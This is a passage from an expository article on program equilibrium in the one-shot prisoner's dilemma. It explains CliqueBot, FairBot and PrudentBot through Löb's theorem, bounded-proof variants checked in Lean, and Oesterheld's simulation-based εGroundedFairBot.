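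In Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the computer that runs the game holds both programs' files, P1 and P2. Each program cooperates if P1 = P2 and defects otherwise. Both designers can submit the same text because it does not specify which file is its own.

### Why two CliqueBots form an equilibrium

If both designers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs output C and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits any other program instead, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot outputs D. The designer who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither designer can gain by changing only their own program, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

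CliqueBot treats all programs other than exact copies of itself the same way, by defecting, so the proof can cover all the alternatives together. A designer who switches to any of them loses at least one point.

CliqueBot is also what Barasz and colleagues call *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. It outputs C only against an exact copy of itself, which also outputs C. So a designer who submits it never gets 0, even if the other designer has never heard of it.

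### The game with three programs

Suppose the designers may submit only CooperateBot, DefectBot or CliqueBot. The table shows the row designer's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot, whose text is different, so it earns 3, as DefectBot does. Both earn 1 against DefectBot. They differ only in the last column, where CliqueBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 1. Always defecting is therefore no longer dominant, and CliqueBot *weakly dominates* it, meaning CliqueBot never does worse and sometimes does better.

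Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. But a designer loses nothing by switching from DefectBot to CliqueBot, and if the other designer has even a 1% chance of submitting CliqueBot, the switch gains 0.01 points on average. With only these three programs, both designers will stay with DefectBot only if each is certain the other will not submit CliqueBot.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a divorcing couple face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a lawyer or act alone. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive toward everyone else, even a spouse who is willing to cooperate but has no lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for both spouses, for the same reason that CliqueBot is weakly dominant in the table.

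These rankings depend on which programs the rules allow. Without CooperateBot, the table above is the one Gauthier used for his transparent people, who choose between always defecting and cooperating only with others who have made the same choice. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, objects that Gauthier left out all the other possible dispositions. One is to cooperate with unconditional defectors and defect against conditional cooperators. If a fourth program in the table did this, DefectBot would earn 3 against it and CliqueBot only 1, so CliqueBot would no longer weakly dominate DefectBot, though a designer would have little reason to submit such a program.

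Wärneryd uses a diagonal argument to prove that no game can include every possible rule for responding to the other player's rule. If a game did, one could define a new rule that responds to each rule in the game with the opposite of the move that rule makes against itself. The new rule would differ from every rule in the game in at least one response, so the game could not have included it. Program games avoid this contradiction because they allow only rules that designers can write as programs that halt. A program that followed the new rule by simulating its opponent would run forever against its own copy, because if it halted, it would have to make the opposite of the move it made.

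Adding programs can change which ones are dominant, but it cannot break up a pair of CliqueBots, because both defect against every newcomer.

### A dilemma in the payoffs but not in the choice of programs

All four outcomes of the base game can still occur. Two CliqueBots produce (C, C), two DefectBots produce (D, D), and CooperateBot against DefectBot produces one of the unequal outcomes, depending on which designer submits which program. The designers can submit different programs, so the objection that two copies can never reach the unequal outcomes does not apply to them. Any match between their programs' moves results from what they submitted.

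Each designer would still rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate with it. The game therefore remains a true prisoner's dilemma under the definition based only on how each player ranks the outcomes.

The game of choosing programs is not one. DefectBot is not dominant in it, and mutual defection is not its only equilibrium outcome.

Howard considers the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so nobody is really playing a prisoner's dilemma. He replies that a more sophisticated program could compare only the subroutines that the two players use in this game and cooperate if they are identical. The two programs might differ in everything else they do, much as human twins are separate people. Howard adds that one could also write two different programs, P and Q, that are not the same individual in any sense and cooperate with each other, though neither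 recognizes its own copy.

He also distinguishes this from cooperation between relatives. For a gene that both players carry, the payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs, which gives the following table.

| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Row: D** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Here cooperating is better by one point whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. Two CliqueBots cooperate even though each designer cares only about their own points.

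### Does this solve the dilemma or replace it?

One can object that this replaces the prisoner's dilemma with another game rather than solving it. Binmore is hard to cite for either side. Besides suggesting the numbers on the foreheads, he wrote in 1987 that if Turing machines (idealized computers) replace the players, the game can begin with an exchange of their Gödel numbers. But Barasz and colleagues note that his analysis rejects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

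In the quoted passage, Binmore warns players against assuming that their opponents reason as they do. He compares a player who does so to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if the others had played "correctly". Binmore argues that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play. By that standard CliqueBot does fairly well, since it scores 3 points against CooperateBot and no opponent can exploit it. But it scores only 1 against an opponent that would have cooperated on slightly different terms.

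Someone who shares Binmore's view of payoffs can accept every number in the three-program table. Submitting CliqueBot reveals only a designer's preference among programs. If the other player's move were already fixed, the same designer would still choose D over C.

The objection that the program game is a different game is correct. Howard acknowledges that he assumes players know each other's algorithms instead of assuming they know each other to be rational. CliqueBot therefore gives players who cannot read each other's code no reason to cooperate, and it does not show that Rapoport or Hofstadter was right about ordinary people in separate rooms.

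Unlike a fine for defecting, letting programs read each other's code leaves the payoffs unchanged and gives the designers new options. Agents that can show each other their code are playing this larger game. Kalai and colleagues also require commitments to be voluntary, so each player can still make an ordinary move in the original game without committing to anything, and the other side cannot respond to that move. In their example with the lawyers, the flexible lawyer remains weakly dominant even with this option.

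### Unequal equilibria and the folk theorem

CliqueBot combines a plan (both cooperate) with a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. A designer can keep the punishment and change the plan. Tennenholtz worked out which plans the punishment can support. His result is called a *folk theorem*, after similar results about repeated games.

The theorem uses each player's *threat point*, the best payoff the player can get when the others try to minimize it. In the base game it is 1, because a player whose opponent defects does best by defecting too. Tennenholtz proves that in any game, if a combination of moves, possibly randomized, gives every player at least their threat point, some program equilibrium produces it. No program equilibrium gives any player less than their threat point. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is because a designer can always guarantee at least 1 by submitting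 DefectBot.

The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself contains a planned move for each player and a punishment for each player who deviates. If all the submitted programs are identical, it uses its own player's number to look up and play the planned move, so identical programs can make different moves. If one designer submits a different program, the other's program applies the punishment, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. It can do this even in a one-round game because it reads the other program before it moves.

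Suppose Row is to cooperate with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. The formula for the base game gives Row 1 + 2*q* − *p* and Column 1 + 2*p* − *q*. Both are at least 1 when

*p* ≤ 2*q* and *q* ≤ 2*p*.

So a plan can be an equilibrium as long as neither side cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
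| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

In the third line, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time, so 40% of the time Row gets 0 and Column gets 3. Row's expected payoff is 1.2. If Row submitted any other program, Column's program would defect and Row would earn at most 1. Column would also lose by changing programs. This is therefore an equilibrium, as equal cooperation is, even though Row's program cooperates with an opponent that sometimes defects. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible between designers with these payoffs, but not that they will achieve it, or on what terms.

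Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger result for games with two players. Tennenholtz's programs randomize independently of each other, which limits their payoffs in some games. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get 0 each. The fair solution is to flip a coin to decide who gives way, for an average of 5 each. Players who randomize independently will sometimes both fight or both give way, so if their average payoffs are equal, they can get at most 3⅛ each.

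In the construction of Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a random number between 0 and 1 along with the plan, and the rules add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If either player chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other chooses, so the players can use it as a fair coin. This allows every average payoff that gives both players at least their threat points to be reached in equilibrium. It adds no new payoffs for the base game, because a player's expected payoff there depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on whether they do so at the same time.

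With so many equilibria, the designers also have to pick the same one. If Row submits the text for equal cooperation and Column submits the text for 100% and 60%, the files differ, both programs defect and each designer gets 1. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without talking first, but think it fairly likely if they can talk, even if nothing they say is binding.

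### One extra space

Even designers who agree on the plan may write it differently. Howard notes that anyone can copy his BASIC program, add spaces to one line and change the stored data to match. The new program cooperates with its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other. This produces a population of types that each cooperate only among themselves because of minute differences, which Howard remarks also happens in the real world.

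If a designer copies Howard's program, adds a space to one of the instructions and forgets to change the stored data, the copy still runs but compares opponents with Howard's original text. It therefore cooperates with the original, which detects the added space and defects, so the careless designer gets 0 and the other gets 3. Adding a space to a copy of Tennenholtz's program does less harm, because both programs compare the same two files, find that they differ and defect.

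LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee's and Howard's own versions of the program would have defected against each other, even with an interpreter that could run both, because one was a formula of recursion theory and the other was in BASIC. Two designers who have the same idea and want the same outcome can therefore still end up with 1 point each. To cooperate, they need to agree on the exact text beforehand as well as read each other's code.

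Requiring an exact copy does help a program avoid being exploited. Biologists have considered a "green-beard" gene that gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic toward others with the label. A mutant with the label but not the altruism would exploit them. Howard notes that in his tournament the label is the program itself, so no program can have the label without the behavior, as long as the code on display is the code that runs. A program that also cooperates with inexact copies has to check that the differences don't change how the other program will treat it.

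CliqueBot could be made more tolerant by giving it a list of acceptable programs. Its designer would have to include only programs that cooperate in return, and LaVictoire and colleagues object that the designers of any cooperating pair must still have anticipated each other. CliqueBot could instead ignore the text and check whether the two programs always behave in the same way. But *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge (2013), points out that this question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every pair. The economist Mikio Nakayama took a middle course with a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with its own copies and with programs that are similar to it in a precisely defined sense.

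A designer doesn't need the two programs to behave identically. Wärneryd concludes that conditional cooperation requires information about what the opponent would do against a cooperator, and that matching texts are only one source of this information. A program could also try to get it from an unfamiliar text, by proving what the other program will do or by running it.

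## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

FairBot reads the other program's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot as a less fragile alternative to CliqueBot. FairBot's move depends on what the other program will do rather than on how its designer wrote it.

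The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A program's text can be encoded as a number, so a claim such as "this program outputs C when it reads that one" becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. FairBot refers to its own code with the same techniques CliqueBot uses.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because a short proof shows that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot because, assuming PA proves no falsehoods, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

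### Why two FairBots seem to be stuck

FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is harder to work out. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the first copy proves that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. No finite proof could do that, so it seems that both searches would fail and both copies would defect.

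The two copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Most people who hear the question expect them to defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection after about five minutes of discussion in small groups.

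### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's result depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*φ* stand for the sentence "there is a PA proof of *φ*", and let PA ⊢ *φ* mean that PA does prove *φ*. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains, □*φ* is a sentence that PA can use inside its own proofs, while PA ⊢ *φ* is a statement that we make about PA from outside. Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence *φ*,

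if PA ⊢ (□*φ* → *φ*), then PA ⊢ *φ*.

In words, if PA can prove that *φ*'s provability implies *φ*, then PA can prove *φ*. So PA can prove □*φ* → *φ* only for sentences *φ* that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because □*φ* → *φ* seems to mean only that PA can be trusted about *φ*, and one might expect PA to prove that for every sentence. If *φ* is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □*φ* → *φ* amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

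The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that PA ⊢ (□*φ* → *φ*).

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *Ψ* that PA proves equivalent to □*Ψ* → *φ*. Roughly, *Ψ* means "if this sentence is provable, then *φ*".
2. If PA proves *Ψ*, it also proves □*Ψ* → *φ*. It proves □*Ψ* as well, because it can check the proof of *Ψ*. Together these give a proof of *φ*. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA ⊢ (□*Ψ* → □*φ*).
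3. By the assumption, □*φ* implies *φ*, so PA ⊢ (□*Ψ* → *φ*).
4. That is equivalent to *Ψ*, so PA ⊢ *Ψ*.
5. PA can check this proof too, so PA ⊢ □*Ψ*. With step 3, this gives PA ⊢ *φ*.

To apply the theorem to FairBot, let *φ* be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If there is a PA proof of *φ*, FairBot's search will find it, and FairBot will cooperate. This follows from FairBot's code, so PA ⊢ (□*φ* → *φ*).
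2. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ *φ*.
3. Each copy's search therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The argument for defection rests on the false assumption that a proof requires tracing each search into the next one. The proof through *Ψ* uses only the fact that FairBot would cooperate if it found a proof.

The same reasoning does not produce mutual defection, because a proof that FairBot defects would not make it defect. FairBot defects when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PA cannot prove that this search will fail without the added assumption that PA is consistent.

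### Two FairBots written differently

The derivation above treats the two moves as one, since both players run the same program. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof for two FairBots with different code. Let *A* be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, from the code of the two programs.
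2. (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), from line 1.
3. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), from lines 2 and 3.
5. *A* ∧ *B*, by Löb's theorem.

A FairBot in BASIC would therefore cooperate with one written as a formula, even if their designers had not agreed on the exact code or did not know of each other. McAfee's and Howard's versions of CliqueBot would have defected against each other.

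The two FairBots do not need to use the same axioms either. They will cooperate if both of their systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and the common system can carry out the argument above. The FairBots' axioms can even contradict each other. If one adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they will still cooperate.

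### Why no program can exploit FairBot

A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the other program will cooperate with it. If PA is sound, the other program cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot never gets 0.

The guarantee can fail if FairBot's axioms are false. For example, the FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent might meet a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, so the program defects. But this FairBot can derive from its false axiom that the program cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

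If FairBot's proof system is sound, no designer can get 3 points against it. The most a designer can get is 2, by submitting another FairBot, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. The same is true of any unexploitable program that cooperates with its own copies.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, argues that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Critch considers two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. A causal decision theorist might object that neither output affects the other, so either program could gain a point by printing D at the last moment. But a program that did so would be a different program, and FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates. The benefit of cooperating comes through the code, which the opponent reads before either program moves.

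### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 points against CooperateBot, but it could get 3 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove two things:

- The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The other program defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes programs that cooperate regardless of what their opponent does. CooperateBot fails it by cooperating with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

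To cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot, a program needs some test that involves a third program. Suppose a program's move depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's move against it, and suppose PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program's test can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the program must cooperate with CooperateBot too. The two differ in how they play against DefectBot, since FairBot defects and CooperateBot cooperates.

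PrudentBot uses PA for the first condition and PA+1 for the second. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires this axiom. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot would cooperate. PA cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

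With PA+1, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate for the following reasons:

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot meets the second condition. PA can check that proof.
2. PrudentBot therefore cooperates if PA proves that FairBot will cooperate with it, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot will.
3. These are the two implications in the first line of the proof for differently written FairBots, and the rest of that proof applies unchanged.

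The same argument proves that two PrudentBots cooperate. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, because of its first condition. The table shows what the row program's designer gets.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against each of these four programs, PrudentBot scores at least as well as any of the others would. It cooperates only when defecting would make the other program defect too, and it takes the 3 points whenever it can.

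Some readers defend FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, since FairBot doesn't take advantage of a trusting opponent. Barasz and colleagues think this view comes from treating the programs as people. They imagine someone with a cold who wants to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends. A designer who would feel bad about exploiting CooperateBot has different payoffs from those in the prisoner's dilemma.

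No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program there is another that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. For example, TrollBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 points against it and PrudentBot gets only 1. Barasz and colleagues reply that they would not expect to meet a TrollBot unless someone had built it on purpose, but they have no formal definition of "best" that excludes such cases.

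PrudentBot can also miss a chance to cooperate with a harmless program. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent will cooperate. The variant is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PA+1 could show that the variant defects against DefectBot only by proving its own consistency, which it cannot do. Using a still stronger system for the second condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs of this kind, without any risk of exploitation.

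### A limit on proof length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as described so far, could not take part in the program game, because the rules require every program to halt. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so a FairBot that met DefectBot would search forever.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every proof of at most *k* characters. It cooperates if one shows that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot if *k* is large enough, but defects if *k* is 10, because no proof is that short.

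Two DupocBots again seem to be stuck, and the argument for defection now looks stronger, since an endless regress certainly won't fit into *k* characters. Löb's original theorem doesn't help, because it gives no limit on the length of the proof. Critch proved a version that does. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let □ₖ*p*(*k*) mean that *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters. In the form that DupocBot needs, the theorem is:

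if ⊢ for all *k*, □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then for some threshold *k̂*, ⊢ for all *k* > *k̂*, *p*(*k*).

Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the premise holds. Therefore *p*(*k*) is true for all *k* above some threshold, and the two programs cooperate.

The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular value mainly requires writing the number down, which takes few symbols. If *k* is a trillion, DupocBot checks proofs of up to a trillion characters, but the number itself has only 40 binary digits. As *k* grows, the limit grows much faster than the length of the proof.

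Critch extends the result to programs that are written differently and have different search limits. The result requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and to search further when the opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough. Critch and colleagues also describe a randomized version that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If *q* is 0.9, two of these programs with large limits both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

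How high the limit must be in practice is an open problem. Levine suggests that mathematicians start with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and record the smallest limit at which the programs cooperate. The search is also slow, because Critch and colleagues define it as checking every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They point out that if the first string happened to be the right proof, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. A practical version would need a good way to guess which proofs to try.

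If a program will in fact cooperate but its code is too tangled for a short proof of this, DupocBot defects against it, just as it does against DefectBot. Designers who want DupocBot's cooperation must therefore make their programs' cooperation easy to prove. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and they answer "no, not yet", partly because the computations are long and partly because the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

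### CupodBot

CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the opposite default. It defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will defect, and otherwise it cooperates. It never exploits a cooperator, as long as its proof system is sound, but other programs can exploit it. With a limit of 10 characters, it cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0, whereas with a limit of a billion it finds the proof and defects.

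For large *k*, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. If there is a short enough proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot finds it and defects. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists, as it did for cooperation between DupocBots.

Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions that are about to open their internal workings to each other. Two institutions may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. Greater openness could then lead each to expect the other to defect, and to defect in response. They suggest that, before opening up, such institutions adopt DupocBot's rule and cooperate once they know that the other side will. The lesson is an analogy, since institutions do not search for formal proofs, but it doesn't require the institutions to have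 identical rules.

People who study these programs can also miss consequences of Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program. A proof that the program will defect also proves the conditional, because the "if" part is then false. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code.

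### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play each other with the same large limit, but they could not prove it. The obvious argument is by symmetry. Exchanging the labels C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two should make opposite moves, and since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects. But exchanging the labels in the code does not exchange them inside the proof system, where C and D might have different definitions and a proof about one might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

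Duclaux and colleagues remove this difficulty by fixing a proof system in which the labels are interchangeable. It consists of PA, two extra symbols for C and D, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length by counting its symbols, and every symbol counts the same. If we exchange C and D throughout a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. The argument then works:

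1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Exchanging the labels turns either of these sentences into the other. So both have a proof within the limit or neither does.
3. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false. A sound system rules this out.
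4. So neither search succeeds, and both programs use their defaults. DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This result holds for every limit *k*, large or small. It settles the problem for this proof system, but the argument does not directly cover systems that treat the two labels differently. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the limit, so DupocBot exploits CupodBot without identifying it as a cooperator.

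Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Readers do not have to trust the models, because Lean checks their proofs, but they do have to make sure that the ten basic definitions mean what they should. About 96,000 of the lines concern one fact that the bounded theorem needs, which is that the system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length grows at most in proportion to that of the original proof. The Lean proof establishes a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the theorem. Another Lean project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, contains human-written proofs about nine programs.

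### When a program must prove that a search fails

The Lean library of Duclaux and colleagues covers matches between twelve programs, or 78 pairs counting each program's match with its own copy. They determined the outcomes of 69 pairs for large limits. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an open question in logic.

One of the nine is DupocBot against a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. DupocBot's code is different, so the program finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within *k* characters, that the other program will cooperate. To do that, it must prove that the other program's search, also limited to *k* characters, finds nothing. If DupocBot finds a proof, both get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, and the other program gets 0.

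There is no general way to prove within *k* characters that a search for a proof of up to *k* characters fails. To show this, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof within that limit that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because finding a proof that the program defects would make it cooperate, so the program defects. If a proof that the search fails also fitted within the limit, it would yield the proof the program was looking for, and the search would have succeeded.

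Whether DupocBot can find its proof is related to how hard it is to prove a limited form of consistency. For any number *n*, the system can prove that no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof's length must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*, but nobody knows whether a proof of roughly *n* symbols exists. If DupocBot could find its proof within the limit, that would settle the question.

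PrudentBot faces the same problem once its searches have a limit. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited searches exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. It defects against CooperateBot and gets 3 points. To cooperate with its own copy, it must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, and hence that one of the copy's searches fails. The original PrudentBot used a stronger proof system for this step, but the new version uses one system and one limit for both conditions. Two designers who submit it get 2 points each if short enough proofs of these failed searches exist; otherwise both programs defect and each designer gets 1.

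## Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent with its own code as the input, waits for a move and copies it. It doesn't need to prove anything, so it can handle code that is too complex for a short proof, such as a large neural network.

Oesterheld told Filan that a program that simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move would work if one designer submitted it first and the other then chose a reply. The second designer would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the program would copy either move. But if both designers submit it, neither program ever makes a move. Program A runs B to find B's move. B's input is A, so B runs A, which runs B again, and so on without end. The instruction to copy also doesn't determine a move, since the two programs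 would match if both cooperated or if both defected.

### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves both problems with a random choice. His program, εGroundedFairBot, follows two steps:

1. With a small probability *ε* (epsilon), cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent with εGroundedFairBot as its input and copy its move.

Two copies of this program halt with probability one. Each run has a chance *ε* of stopping the chain, so the probability that the chain continues past *n* runs is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If *ε* is 0.1, about 35% of chains continue past ten runs, 0.5% past fifty and 0.003% past a hundred. The average chain has 1/*ε* runs, in this case ten, which are the program whose move counts and nine simulations. An endless chain is still possible, so the rules of the program game must either allow programs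 that halt only with probability one or assign a default move, such as D, to a program that never halts.

The two copies also cooperate. The last run in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, the run that started it copies that move, and so on back to the program whose move counts. The other designer's program runs its own chain, perhaps of a different length, and also cooperates. If the last run in each chain defected instead, both programs would defect.

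### What the other designer can gain

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* when it faces εGroundedFairBot. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*. By the formula for the base game, the opponent's designer gets

1 + 2[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2*ε* + *q*(1 − 2*ε*).

When *ε* is below 1/2, the expected payoff increases with *q*, so the best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns 2. At exactly 1/2 every reply earns 2, and above 1/2 defecting is better. Two copies therefore form a program equilibrium when *ε* is above 0 and no more than 1/2. The upper limit depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 when they are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

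A smaller *ε* reduces what a defector can gain but makes the chain of simulations longer.

| *ε* | DefectBot's designer gets | εGroundedFairBot's designer gets against DefectBot | Average runs in a chain between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 100 |

εGroundedFairBot gives the simulated opponent the same input that the real one receives. A program designed to do better by cooperating in simulations and defecting when the move counts therefore cannot tell which run it is in, unless something else, such as the computer's clock, reveals it.

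A program that tests its opponent against a program other than itself can be exploited. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot. This avoids long chains, but an opponent can exploit it by checking whether the program it faces ignores its input. If so, the opponent copies that program's move, and otherwise it defects. The opponent therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against the program that tested it, and gets 3.

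### Rounds that never happen

Oesterheld compares his program to *tit-for-tat*, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The run that stops the chain corresponds to the first round, and the real move corresponds to the last.

The payoffs match too. Suppose two players repeat the base game with a 10% chance of stopping after each round, so that they play ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 12. Dividing by ten rounds gives 1.2, which is what DefectBot's designer gets against εGroundedFairBot when *ε* is 0.1. Oesterheld proves more generally that programs built from strategies for repeated games inherit properties of those strategies.

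The base game is still one-shot in the sense that the real programs make one pair of moves and each designer receives one payoff, which is still 3, 2, 1 or 0. Unlike the rounds of Flood and Dresher's experiment, the earlier rounds here are only computations and, as Oesterheld puts it, "don't actually happen". Nobody gains 3 points from a simulated defection, and neither designer can retaliate after the real one.

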